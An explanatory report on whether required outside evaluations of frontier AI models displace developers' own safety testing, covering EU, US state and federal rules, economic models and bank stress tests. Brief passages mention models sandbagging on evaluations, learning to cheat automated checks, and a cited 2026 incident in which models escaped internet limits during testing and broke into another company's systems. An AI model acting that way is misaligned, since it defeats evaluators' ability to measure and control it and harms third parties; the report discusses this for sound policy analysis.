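# Do required outside evaluations of AI models displace developers' own safety testing?

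## What outside testing AI developers must accept, and why it might weaken their own

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, run evaluations from early in training until long after release. Governments have recently begun to require that outsiders also test these models, or at least check the company's safety work. Few people have the skills to do either. Required outside tests might therefore take staff and attention away from the tests a developer would have designed for itself, which are the most likely to catch risks specific to its own model. The seriousness of this problem depends partly on what the rules require, and so far they require less than the phrase "mandatory testing" suggests.

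### What an evaluation involves

Developers need evaluations because models gain their abilities by training on enormous amounts of text and practice tasks, rather than being written line by line. Nobody decides in advance whether a model will be able to find a security flaw in banking software, for example, so testers have to find out after training what it can do.

The simplest evaluations are sets of questions with known answers. Others give the model a computer and a task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. In red-teaming, testers attack the model's safeguards to try to get help it should refuse. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the European Union's code of practice on AI safety, lists all of these methods along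 with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.

Scores depend a good deal on the tester. A model that fails a task with a bare prompt and one attempt may succeed with better tools, more time to reason and fifty attempts. A refusal can look like inability, so testers prefer a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. A model may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to overcome these problems and bring out the model's full ability. It is slow engineering work, and people who already know the model start with an advantage.

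### What a developer's own tests cover

A developer's own testing means the evaluations it designs and runs on its own models. During training, engineers run cheap automated tests on saved copies of the model to see which abilities are appearing. They test more intensively in the weeks before release, when they have a near-final version and can attack its safeguards. After release, the developer can monitor how people use the model, collect incident reports and pay outsiders to find bugs. It may also test the models it uses internally, where AI agents now write code and help run experiments with access that no customer gets.

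Much of this depends on things that only the firm knows. Suppose a developer taught a model to program by rewarding it whenever its code passed a set of automatic checks, and the engineers later noticed that the checks had flaws. They will want to know whether the model has learned to cheat on checks in general, and they know which kinds of cheating to look for. An outsider with the finished model and a set of coding problems has no particular reason to test for these. The same goes for unreleased product plans, odd behaviour in the training logs, and near misses that the press never reported.

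Outside evaluators have mostly worked without such knowledge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how they typically test a copy of the model through an external interface. This makes it hard to judge risks from the systems around the model, such as how well the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether a sealed test environment is really sealed. The paper cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with continuing access to its systems and staff.

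Developers' own testing is still not sufficient, because a developer has a launch date to meet and a product to sell, and its engineers share one another's assumptions. These are the reasons for requiring outside evaluations, and they would still apply even if such evaluations displaced some internal testing.

### The rules as of December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring outside testing. Its AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the European market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign take on its requirements for outside testing. Those that don't sign must satisfy the Act some other way. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that five to fifteen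 providers would fall under these duties. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they also warned that the Act's threshold for computing power might soon capture hundreds of models.

Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code must fully assess the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyber attack; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also search for others. For each risk, qualified independent evaluators have to test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations", so the Code does not allow a developer to leave all the testing to outsiders.

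A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older model that counts as a safe reference. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to come about, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks (apart from minor gains that add no material risk), and there must be no known difference between the models that is likely to increase the risk. The second is when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. It must search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable.

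The Code lists what evaluation teams need, whether they are internal or external. Their members should have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. A doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work would each be a sign of that. The developer must give them suitable access to the model, which can include its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need computing power, engineering support, relevant information about training data and past results, and enough time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, according to the European Commission text. When the team is external, someone at the developer has to arrange all of this.

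After releasing a model, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow a few ground rules, and they can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days.

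The Code also requires developers' internal teams to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing meant to find unexpected behaviour, and lighter tests at set points through the model's life. Although this work is required, the developer still picks the methods, so it remains own testing in the sense above. The Code therefore sets a minimum for own testing as well as requiring outside testing.

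Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year for a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework and is not a test of the model. The governor signed the requirement into law on July 6, 2026, as part of SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), identifies it as the first state law to mandate such audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the audit report.

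The Illinois law covers outside testing of the models themselves only through disclosure requirements. A developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", according to the act's text as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. When it releases a model, it must also disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These provisions would make a developer that uses no outside testers look bad, but they set no minimum amount of outside testing.

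California has so far provided for outside checks on AI without requiring developers to use them. Under SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026, a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which summarises the enacted version, lists duties for the agency and those organisations but none for developers. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. This may change, because Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’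 are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, relies mainly on transparency and does not require any developer to commission an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine confirms. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the three states' laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. All three require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue transparency reports, and send risk assessments and incident reports to the state.

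Congress has passed nothing comparable. The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size and include independent audits and continuing risk assessments. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on third-party audits. Trahan's November 19 outline would instead let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that no full text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico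 report that the revision would add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A more intrusive proposal came on November 10. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a covered model before its release for capabilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer says he wants government staff to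 do the testing because outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

All other outside testing is voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with a strong technical staff, but it has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs of the EU Code pointed out, and it tests models by agreement with developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directs US agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor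 and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) described the arrangement as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to host embedded evaluators.

| Rule or arrangement | Force in December 2026 | Form of the outside check | Whose staff do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, before release | Binds its signatories | Free-form evaluation | Outside evaluators test; the developer's engineers provide access and support |
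| EU Code, after release | Binds its signatories | Free-form research on the released model | Outside evaluators; the developer selects them and runs the access |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Compliance audit | The auditor; the developer's staff produce records and answer questions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; agency deadline under SB 813 in 2028 | None required of developers | The state and the verification organisations |
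| New York RAISE Act | Law; effective January 2027 | None | The developer's own staff write the framework and reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Independent audit | Auditors, with records from the developer |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Government evaluation before release | National Security Agency staff, with material from the developer |
| US and UK institute agreements | Voluntary | Free-form evaluation | Government testers, with the developer's support |
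| White House accord | Voluntary | External audit | Auditors, with records from the developer |

A standardised test is one that every firm takes in the same form, so that outsiders can compare the results. Much of the worry about displacement is that developers who all face the same test will all study for it. None of the rules in force clearly imposes such a test. The closest is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The Code implements that phrase by requiring rigorous methods suited to the model and the risk, but it prescribes no common test. Developers even choose, within general criteria, the benchmarks that can excuse them from outside evaluation.

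Testing could still become standardised in other ways. California's agency must convene working groups on standards for verification. An earlier draft of SB 813 went further and would have had a state commission publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing models, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In October Senator Maria Cantwell proposed federal risk-based standards and continuous testing by government and independent experts. Common tests could also emerge without a law requiring them. If a handful of organisations do most of the outside testing, they will want to reuse what they have built, so even a rule that permits any method could lead to much the same cyber test at every developer.

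### Four ways to lose own testing, and one way to gain it

Displacement is a fall in the amount or quality of a developer's own testing caused by required outside testing. It is hard to establish because nobody can observe what testing the same developer would have done at the same time without the requirement. If a developer doubles its testing in a year, the requirement may still have displaced some if the developer would otherwise have tripled it. A developer that halves its testing may have done so because a rival was about to launch.

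But different causes should have different observable effects, which can help tell them apart. For example, a developer might test its models for cyber capability, biological capability and manipulation, and a new rule might require outside evaluators to test only the first two.

Outside testing could most directly weaken a developer's own by taking up staff time. Outside evaluators need working access, documentation, computing power and somebody to fix the test software when it breaks, and the people who can help are often the people who build the developer's own tests. Suppose there are twenty of them and eight weeks between a near-final model and its release, which makes 160 person-weeks. One outside evaluation that occupies three of them for the Code's 20 business days uses 12 person-weeks, or 7.5%. If separate teams cover all four of the Code's named risks and each needs as much help,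 the total is 48 person-weeks, or 30%. The example is invented, but the conflict is plausible because both kinds of testing need the same model in the same few weeks. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more outside assessment, concede that it "may slow or displace other work", and they suggest contract templates and dedicated company liaisons to reduce the problem. In the three-risk case, a shortage of staff time would lead the developer to postpone or drop tests in all three areas, including manipulation, mainly around the outside evaluators' visits. The effect should shrink once the developer hires more people.

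Hiring would not help if the problem is managers' attention. Senior executives discuss results that a regulator reads or that can delay a launch, but not a speculative internal test of manipulation. Over time, companies may direct budgets and promotions towards the externally graded work, even when they have plenty of engineers. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, and that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. If attention is the problem, testing for cyber and biology risks should hold steady or grow while testing for manipulation declines, and this pattern should last all year round.

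A compliance audit could have a similar effect. The auditor checks a developer against its published framework, so each unusual test the developer promises there is another commitment it could fail to meet. A cautious lawyer might advise promising fewer. If frameworks grew vaguer after the Illinois audits began, and developers also cut back the tests behind them, that would be a sign of this effect.

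A developer can also keep testing just as much but copy the official test, because passing it matters. Only the content of its tests would show the change, since hours and budgets would stay the same. Its cyber tests, for example, would become more like the outside evaluators', predict the official score more accurately, and find fewer unexpected problems. If every developer does this, their tests will all miss the same problems. The EU Code partly guards against this by barring developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of pre-release outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. That rule helps little once a test is public or its designers have described it in detail.

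A developer may also rely on the outside evaluation, deciding not to test for cyber risk because a competent outsider already has. Sometimes this is sensible, since two identical tests are a waste, and the Code does not require signatories to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. It does damage when the outsider didn't know enough to look in the right place. In the three-risk case, reliance would reduce the developer's own testing in cyber and biology but not in manipulation, the reverse of what happens when managers chase grades. The temptation to rely on the outsider grows if its verdict also protects the developer in court. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given a certified model's developer a rebuttable presumption, in lawsuits over injury or damage, that it had taken reasonable care. The enacted version does not include this provision, according to the digests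 that CalMatters collects.

It is at least as easy to imagine outside scrutiny making a firm test more, an effect economists call crowding in. A developer that doesn't want outsiders to find an embarrassing flaw first will look harder beforehand. An outside finding can give engineers ideas for many related internal tests, and they can keep using the access tools they built for the outside evaluators. A legal duty may also strengthen the safety team's case for funding. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has similarly argued that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing merely for show. The evidence for crowding in would be new tests that the outsiders did not run, especially tests that engineers can trace to an outside finding or to the prospect of an outside evaluation. An increase in testing hours would not be enough, because rehearsing for the official test increases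 them too.

Several of these effects could occur in one company at once, and the net result could be more internal testing or less. Public documents will help only a little in separating the effects. Developers publish accounts of the tests they ran on a new model, and the transparency reports in Illinois will add the extent of third-party involvement, but nobody publishes a list of tests that were planned but dropped. Finding those would take internal planning records or engineers willing to talk.

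AI developers have faced outside testing requirements for a short time at most, but large banks have faced something similar since the 2008 financial crisis. In the supervisory stress test, the US Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate each large bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. For years the law also required banks to run stress tests with their own models. This is the closest parallel to a standardised outside test that sits beside a firm's own testing, so it can help show how a common test affects a firm's own models. In resolution plans, or living wills, each bank sets out how it could fail in an orderly way. The regulator left the writing to the bank, which knows its own business best, and then judged the result. These plans can help show whether a firm that must write about its own particular risks will write anything useful.

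## What economic models predict when one kind of testing is required

Economists have studied a similar problem in schools and factories, where an employer can measure one part of a job but not the rest. In their models, pushing workers towards the measured part sometimes makes them neglect the rest and sometimes leads them to do more of both. Which happens depends on a few costs and rewards, most of which someone could estimate at least roughly for an AI developer.

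### Rewarding one task when two matter

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the example of teacher pay. If a school pays teachers according to their students' scores in basic skills, the teachers may work with more energy, but they may also drop work that develops curiosity or clear writing, because the exam does not cover it. The school wants both kinds of teaching but can pay only for what it can measure, and each teacher decides how to divide their time.

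In a simple version of the model, a worker does an amount t₁ of measured work and t₂ of unmeasured work, which together take time and effort C(t₁, t₂). The employer pays α for each unit of measured work and nothing for unmeasured work. People still do some unmeasured work, out of interest or conscience, until doing more would become a burden.

What happens next depends on two properties of the cost. C₂₂ is the rate at which further unmeasured work gets harder, and the model takes it to be positive. C₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of measured work raises the cost of doing a little more unmeasured work. If a higher α leads the worker to do dt₁ more measured work, unmeasured work changes by

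dt₂ = −(C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) × dt₁

When C₁₂ is positive, rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. When C₁₂ is zero, the reward doesn't affect the unmeasured task. When C₁₂ is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, so the reward increases effort on both. For an AI developer, C₁₂ would be positive if the same engineers ran the required tests and the developer's own, and work on one left them less energy for the other. It would be negative if building the required tests gave those engineers tools they could reuse in the developer's own tests.

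The best reward for measured work depends on the same ratio. If measurement is perfect, it is α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂), where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work. If each extra unit of measured work drives out half a unit of unmeasured work, and unmeasured work is worth twice as much per unit, the best reward is zero even though the measured work is useful.

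Holmstrom and Milgrom spend much of the paper on a stricter case, in which an hour of work is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Any payment for measured work then draws all of the worker's attention to it, because time spent on anything else is unpaid. They use this to explain why contracts for remodelling a house seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The owner can measure the completion date but not the care taken, so a bonus would lead the contractor to neglect care, without which the job is worthless.

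A legal requirement can affect testing differently from a payment. If a rule requires a fixed number of hours of testing and nothing depends on the results, then in the case where only total attention matters, the developer's own testing falls by exactly that number of hours. If a launch depends on the results, however, each further hour of preparation may also help the developer pass, and the rule acts more like a bonus. The amount of displacement may therefore depend as much on the consequences of a bad score as on how much testing the rule requires.

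Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend that an employer who can divide a job give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. The employer can then reward the measured work strongly without causing anyone to neglect the rest. Having outside evaluators run the required tests closely resembles this arrangement, but the arrangement works less well the more help those evaluators need from the developer's engineers.

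### A test in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested the prediction on 126 workers at five makers of clocks and electronics in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and wedging parts into clock modules. Their employers counted each person's output but inspected at most 5% of the goods and kept no record of who had made a faulty one. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit, so they could detect any drop in quality that the workers thought nobody could trace.

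The researchers ran nine sessions, typically of three days, and collected 2,272 hourly observations. After a baseline round, a random half of the workers got a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others got only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by an estimated 72.4%. The size of the increase in defects is less certain than its direction. On simple averages, workers made 1.2% of all possible defects with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The 72.4% estimate comes from comparing each worker's own rounds on a logarithmic scale. Because about a quarter of the hours had no defects, the researchers had to add a tiny number to each rate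 before taking logarithms. They report the same pattern without logarithms.

The effect also depended on how the factory normally paid. Among workers on a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7% and defects did not rise significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. Similarly, an AI developer already working hard to do well on public benchmarks might shift less effort to a common test if it became compulsory. But factories chose their own pay systems, so other differences between them could account for some of the gap.

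The number of clocks without defects still rose. A manager who cared only about that number would have been pleased, and might never have learned that quality had fallen.

Most earlier studies had found little or no such trade-off. Hong and colleagues think this is because managers in those studies could usually see the unrewarded part of the work. Hossain and List had run an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found that a bonus for quantity did not lower quality. This suggests that rules making a developer's own testing visible may help protect it, even if nobody grades it.

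### One hundred staff-weeks

An invented example shows how much can depend on who does the required testing. A developer's testing team has 100 staff-weeks for each release, which it can divide between standard tests designed by someone else and tests of its own. It finds 3√s problems with s weeks of standard tests and 4√d problems with d weeks of its own tests. The square roots mean that each extra week of either kind finds fewer problems than the week before.

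The team does best when one more week of either kind of testing would find the same number of problems, which happens at s = 36 and d = 64. A regulator then requires 64 weeks of standard tests.

| Case | Weeks of standard tests | Weeks of own tests | Standard findings | Own findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team chooses freely | 36 | 64 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Same team must do 64 standard weeks | 64 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
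| Same requirement, 28 extra staff-weeks | 64 | 64 | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Outsiders do the 64 weeks and need 19 weeks of help | 64 | 81 | 24 | 36 | 60 |

When the same team has to do everything, the number of problems it finds itself falls by a quarter, but the total number found falls by only 4%. A regulator who counted all problems found would barely notice the change. But if the missed problems take inside knowledge to find, nobody else is likely to find them.

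Adding 28 staff-weeks restores the team's own findings to 32. This removes the displacement only if the developer would not have hired those people without the requirement. If it would have, the requirement still reduces the team's own findings by about four, because with 128 staff-weeks and no requirement, the team would have put about 82 into its own tests and found 36 problems with them, and about 57 overall.

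Outside evaluators improve matters mainly by taking over the 36 weeks of standard testing that the developer's team used to do. The team would have less time for tests of its own design only if the evaluators needed more than 36 weeks of its help. A developer might not be able to hand over the standard tests, however, because the EU Code asks for outside evaluation on top of internal evaluation. If the team kept those tests and still spent 19 weeks helping the evaluators, it would have only 45 weeks left for tests of its own design, and its own findings would drop from 32 to about 27.

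The most important assumption is that the standard tests and the team's own tests never find the same problem. If the team's own tests would have caught half of the standard findings anyway, the best split would put only about 12 weeks into standard tests. Requiring the same team to spend 64 weeks on them would then cut the number of different problems found from about 43 to 36, a loss of 16% instead of 4%.

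The example also treats every problem as equally serious and every tester as able to do either job. And it assumes that the team was already dividing its time well, which a developer with a launch date may not do. If it wasn't, a requirement can improve testing overall and still displace the developer's own tests. For example, a team that had neglected standard tests, giving them only 9 weeks, would have found 9 problems with them and 38 with its own tests. The requirement would raise the total from 47 to 48 but cut the number found by the team's own tests by more than a third.

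### Secret tests and published ones

A common test can change how a firm uses its own knowledge even if the test takes no staff time. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2017) models a bank that chooses between a safe portfolio and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky portfolio would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only a rough estimate from its own model, and fails the bank if that estimate falls below a pass mark. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe portfolio at some cost. The bank always gains more from the risky portfolio than society does, so it sometimes prefers the risky portfolio when society would be better off with the safe one.

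If the model is secret, the bank has to guess whether it will pass. Call its chance of passing p, its gain from the risky portfolio u, and its cost of failing c. It invests only if

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c

For example, a bank that gains 10 if a portfolio passes and loses 30 if it fails will choose the portfolio only if it has at least a 75% chance of passing. Better portfolios are more likely to pass, so the bank avoids the ones it knows to be poor. But if the loss from failing is very large, the bank also avoids portfolios that would have been good for everybody.

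If the regulator reveals its model, the bank knows in advance whether it would pass, and it invests whenever it would, even when it knows that the model has underestimated the risk. Regulators fear this kind of gaming, and the Federal Reserve kept its models secret for this reason. But revealing the model also lets the bank make sound investments that it would otherwise have avoided out of caution. Revealing the model is therefore better when the additional investments would, on balance, do more good than harm.

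The bank's own knowledge affects its decision only when the model is secret. Leitner and Williams assume the bank has that knowledge at no cost. If the bank had to pay analysts for it, it would have much less reason to do so when the model is published. AI testing faces a similar danger, because a developer that knows exactly which test decides whether it can launch has less use for a test of its own that might give a different result.

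A regulator can keep its model secret and still reduce banks' excessive caution by lowering the pass mark. That works badly if banks differ a great deal, because a mark low enough to reassure a timid bank lets a reckless one take too much risk. The regulator can also reveal a little about its model. Leitner and Williams's 2020 summary, also titled *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, describes a regulator that promises to tell a bank whenever its model gives an asset a very high value, so a bank that hears nothing has reason not to invest. The summary adds that if the regulator publishes how its model treats a few sample portfolios, too many banks may buy them because they know how they will be scored. Sample tasks from an official AI test could likewise draw too much of developers' attention.

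Whether to announce what a test covers may also depend on who is taking it. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to speed traps. If there are few police, it is better to tell drivers where they are, so that people at least slow down on those roads. If there are many, or if fines are high compared with the benefit of speeding, secrecy makes people slow down everywhere. Similarly, students who find learning hard do better when they know what the exam covers, while quick learners do better with a vaguer one. A developer with hardly any testing staff might likewise learn most from a published minimum, and a well-staffed one from a test it could not predict. However, Lazear assumes the examiner knows what students ought to learn, while Leitner and Williams assume a regulator that knows less than the bank, which seems closer to the position of someone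 testing a new AI model.

Publishing results can push firms towards the same choices even if the regulator keeps its model secret. In *Stress tests and model monoculture* (2024), Rhee and Dogra note that an imperfect test will label some healthy banks as risky. To avoid that label, banks choose portfolios that the regulator regards as safe. This leads to what Rhee and Dogra call model monoculture, in which firms rely on similar views of risk and so share blind spots.

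Outside scrutiny can also discourage a firm from finding things out. In Leitner and Yilmaz (2019), *Regulating a model*, a bank can build several risk models and choose which to show its regulator, but the regulator can discover the others by monitoring the bank. Monitoring leads the bank to produce less information, presumably because it could no longer hide unfavorable results. An AI developer might likewise avoid tests whose results it would not want an embedded evaluator or auditor to read. This could happen even if the developer had plenty of staff and no official test to copy. But Leitner and Yilmaz also found that banks produce more information when public models are more precise, so good outside tools could lead developers to do more testing of their own.

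### Reasons to expect more own testing

The simplest reason a requirement might increase a developer's own testing is that both kinds of test can share tools. In the staff-week example, the team that had to do everything itself had 36 weeks left for its own tests. If the tools it built for the standard tests made those weeks 8% more productive, its total findings would return to 50. For the findings from its own tests to return to 32, those weeks would have to become a third more productive. An 8% gain seems plausible where both kinds of test use the same software to run a model thousands of times and record what it does. A gain of a third seems unlikely, especially for a test such as one for manipulation, which has little in common with a simulated cyber attack.

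A requirement can also lead a company to hire people it would not otherwise have hired, and they may have time left after the required work is done. If an outside evaluation needs two specialists for one month and the company employs them all year, they can spend the other eleven months on the company's own tests. This works better for one developer than for all of them at once, because if few people have the skills, a developer that hires two specialists may be taking them from a rival or from the outside evaluators.

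Fear of embarrassment is harder to judge, because an outside evaluator also acts as a safety net. Suppose a model has a flaw, and H is the developer's expected loss if it ships. One of the developer's own tests would catch the flaw with probability p, so without outsiders the test is worth p × H. Now add an outside evaluator who will catch the flaw with probability q if the developer misses it, at a cost to the developer of L in delay and bad publicity. The test is then worth

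p × (q × L + (1 − q) × H)

Outside evaluation makes a developer test more only if L is greater than H, meaning the developer would rather ship the flaw than have the outsider find it.

For instance, if the flaw carries a 10% chance of an incident that costs the company $50 million, H is $5 million. With p at 60% and q at 50%, the developer's own test is worth $3 million when there is no outside evaluator. If an outside finding would delay the launch at a cost of $8 million, the test is worth $3.9 million. If the evaluator instead reports in confidence and the fix costs only $1 million, the test is worth $1.8 million, and the developer has more reason to leave the work to the outsider. Confidential, cooperative evaluations, which may be the easiest kind for a developer to accept, are therefore also the most likely to make it test less.

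There is some evidence that banks rely on official scrutiny in this way. Bisetti (2023) studied smaller US banks after a reporting rule change, announced in November 2005, reduced the Federal Reserve's monitoring of them. The banks spent more on outside professionals, mainly for advice on internal controls, which suggests that private checks had been lower because official ones existed. The added spending did not fully replace the lost monitoring, since these banks also managed their reported earnings more aggressively during the financial crisis.

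Customers could give developers more reason to fear exposure. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe, so its developer can charge them more for a safer one. Competition between those companies generally increases the developer's investment in safety. A published outside evaluation would help these customers see which model is safer and so raise L, the cost of being caught with a flaw. But if customers treated an official pass as good enough, a developer would earn nothing by testing beyond what the pass requires.

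*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites cases where the British and American government institutes found safety issues before release and developers then fixed them. It also reports that developers have said outside review strengthens their internal evaluation. Developers have an incentive to say this, and they could evaluate better in one area while doing less in another, so this is stronger evidence that outside tests are useful than that developers do more testing of their own overall. The encouraging letter in the Chinese factories gave a cleaner result, raising output by about 9% over the baseline with no significant change in defects. Apparently, workers who felt noticed could produce more without neglecting quality, provided they weren't paid for the extra output.

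### Which quantities decide the sign

Both kinds of effect fit into one formula if the developer gains something from testing as well as paying for it. Let V(t₁, t₂) be its own gain from t₁ weeks of required testing and t₂ weeks of own testing, for example through fewer incidents and better sales. If a rule sets t₁ and the developer then chooses t₂, each extra required week changes own testing by

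dt₂ ÷ dt₁ = (V₁₂ − C₁₂) ÷ (C₂₂ − V₂₂)

V₂₂ describes how the developer's gain from further testing of its own changes as it does more. The denominator is positive as long as the developer's own testing has diminishing returns and rising costs, so the sign of the fraction depends on the numerator. V₁₂ is how much required testing raises the value of the developer's own testing to the developer, and C₁₂ is again how much it raises the cost. The developer does more of its own testing if V₁₂ is larger than C₁₂, and less if it is smaller.

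The cost term C₁₂ depends on how many weeks of help outsiders need, how much testing they do in the developer's place, how soon new staff become useful, and how many tools carry over. V₁₂ depends on how likely the outsider is to find what the developer would have found, and on whether L exceeds H. V₁₂ can be negative, as it is when a confidential evaluation works as a safety net.

These quantities can differ between risks within the same company. A published outside test for cyber attack may find many of the flaws a developer has missed, which gives the developer a strong reason to look for them first. But if a flaw comes from a training mistake that only the company's engineers know about, q is close to zero, and fear of exposure adds almost no incentive to test for it. If the required cyber evaluation takes up those engineers' time, the developer could end up testing more for cyber attack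 and less for the flaw that only it could have found.

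## The Federal Reserve's stress test and the banks' own tests, 2009 to 2026

Large American banks have faced an official stress test alongside their own for most of the time since the 2008 financial crisis. Several officials at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, have argued that the Fed's test could weaken the banks' own risk work. But they were mostly predicting what banks would do, and they did not all blame the same feature of the test.

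### How the two tests fit together

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders stand to lose before its depositors and other creditors do. Regulators measure it as a share of the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. A stress test estimates how far that share would fall in a crisis.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Fed gives the banks a recession scenario by February 15 each year, which it builds by choosing a path for unemployment and then fitting the other variables around it. In the scenario that the Federal Reserve (2026) set in February 2026, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock and the default of their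 largest counterparty. Every bank gets the same recession, so supervisors can compare the results.

The banks send the Fed detailed records of their loans and other assets, and the Fed runs these through its own models. Bernanke (2013), then the Fed's chairman, reported in *Stress Testing Banks* that the Fed had records on more than 350 million consumer loans and 200,000 commercial loans from 18 firms, and used more than 40 models to project different kinds of losses and revenues. Fed experts who did not work on the test checked the models.

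Since 2020 the result has set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio) + (a year's planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

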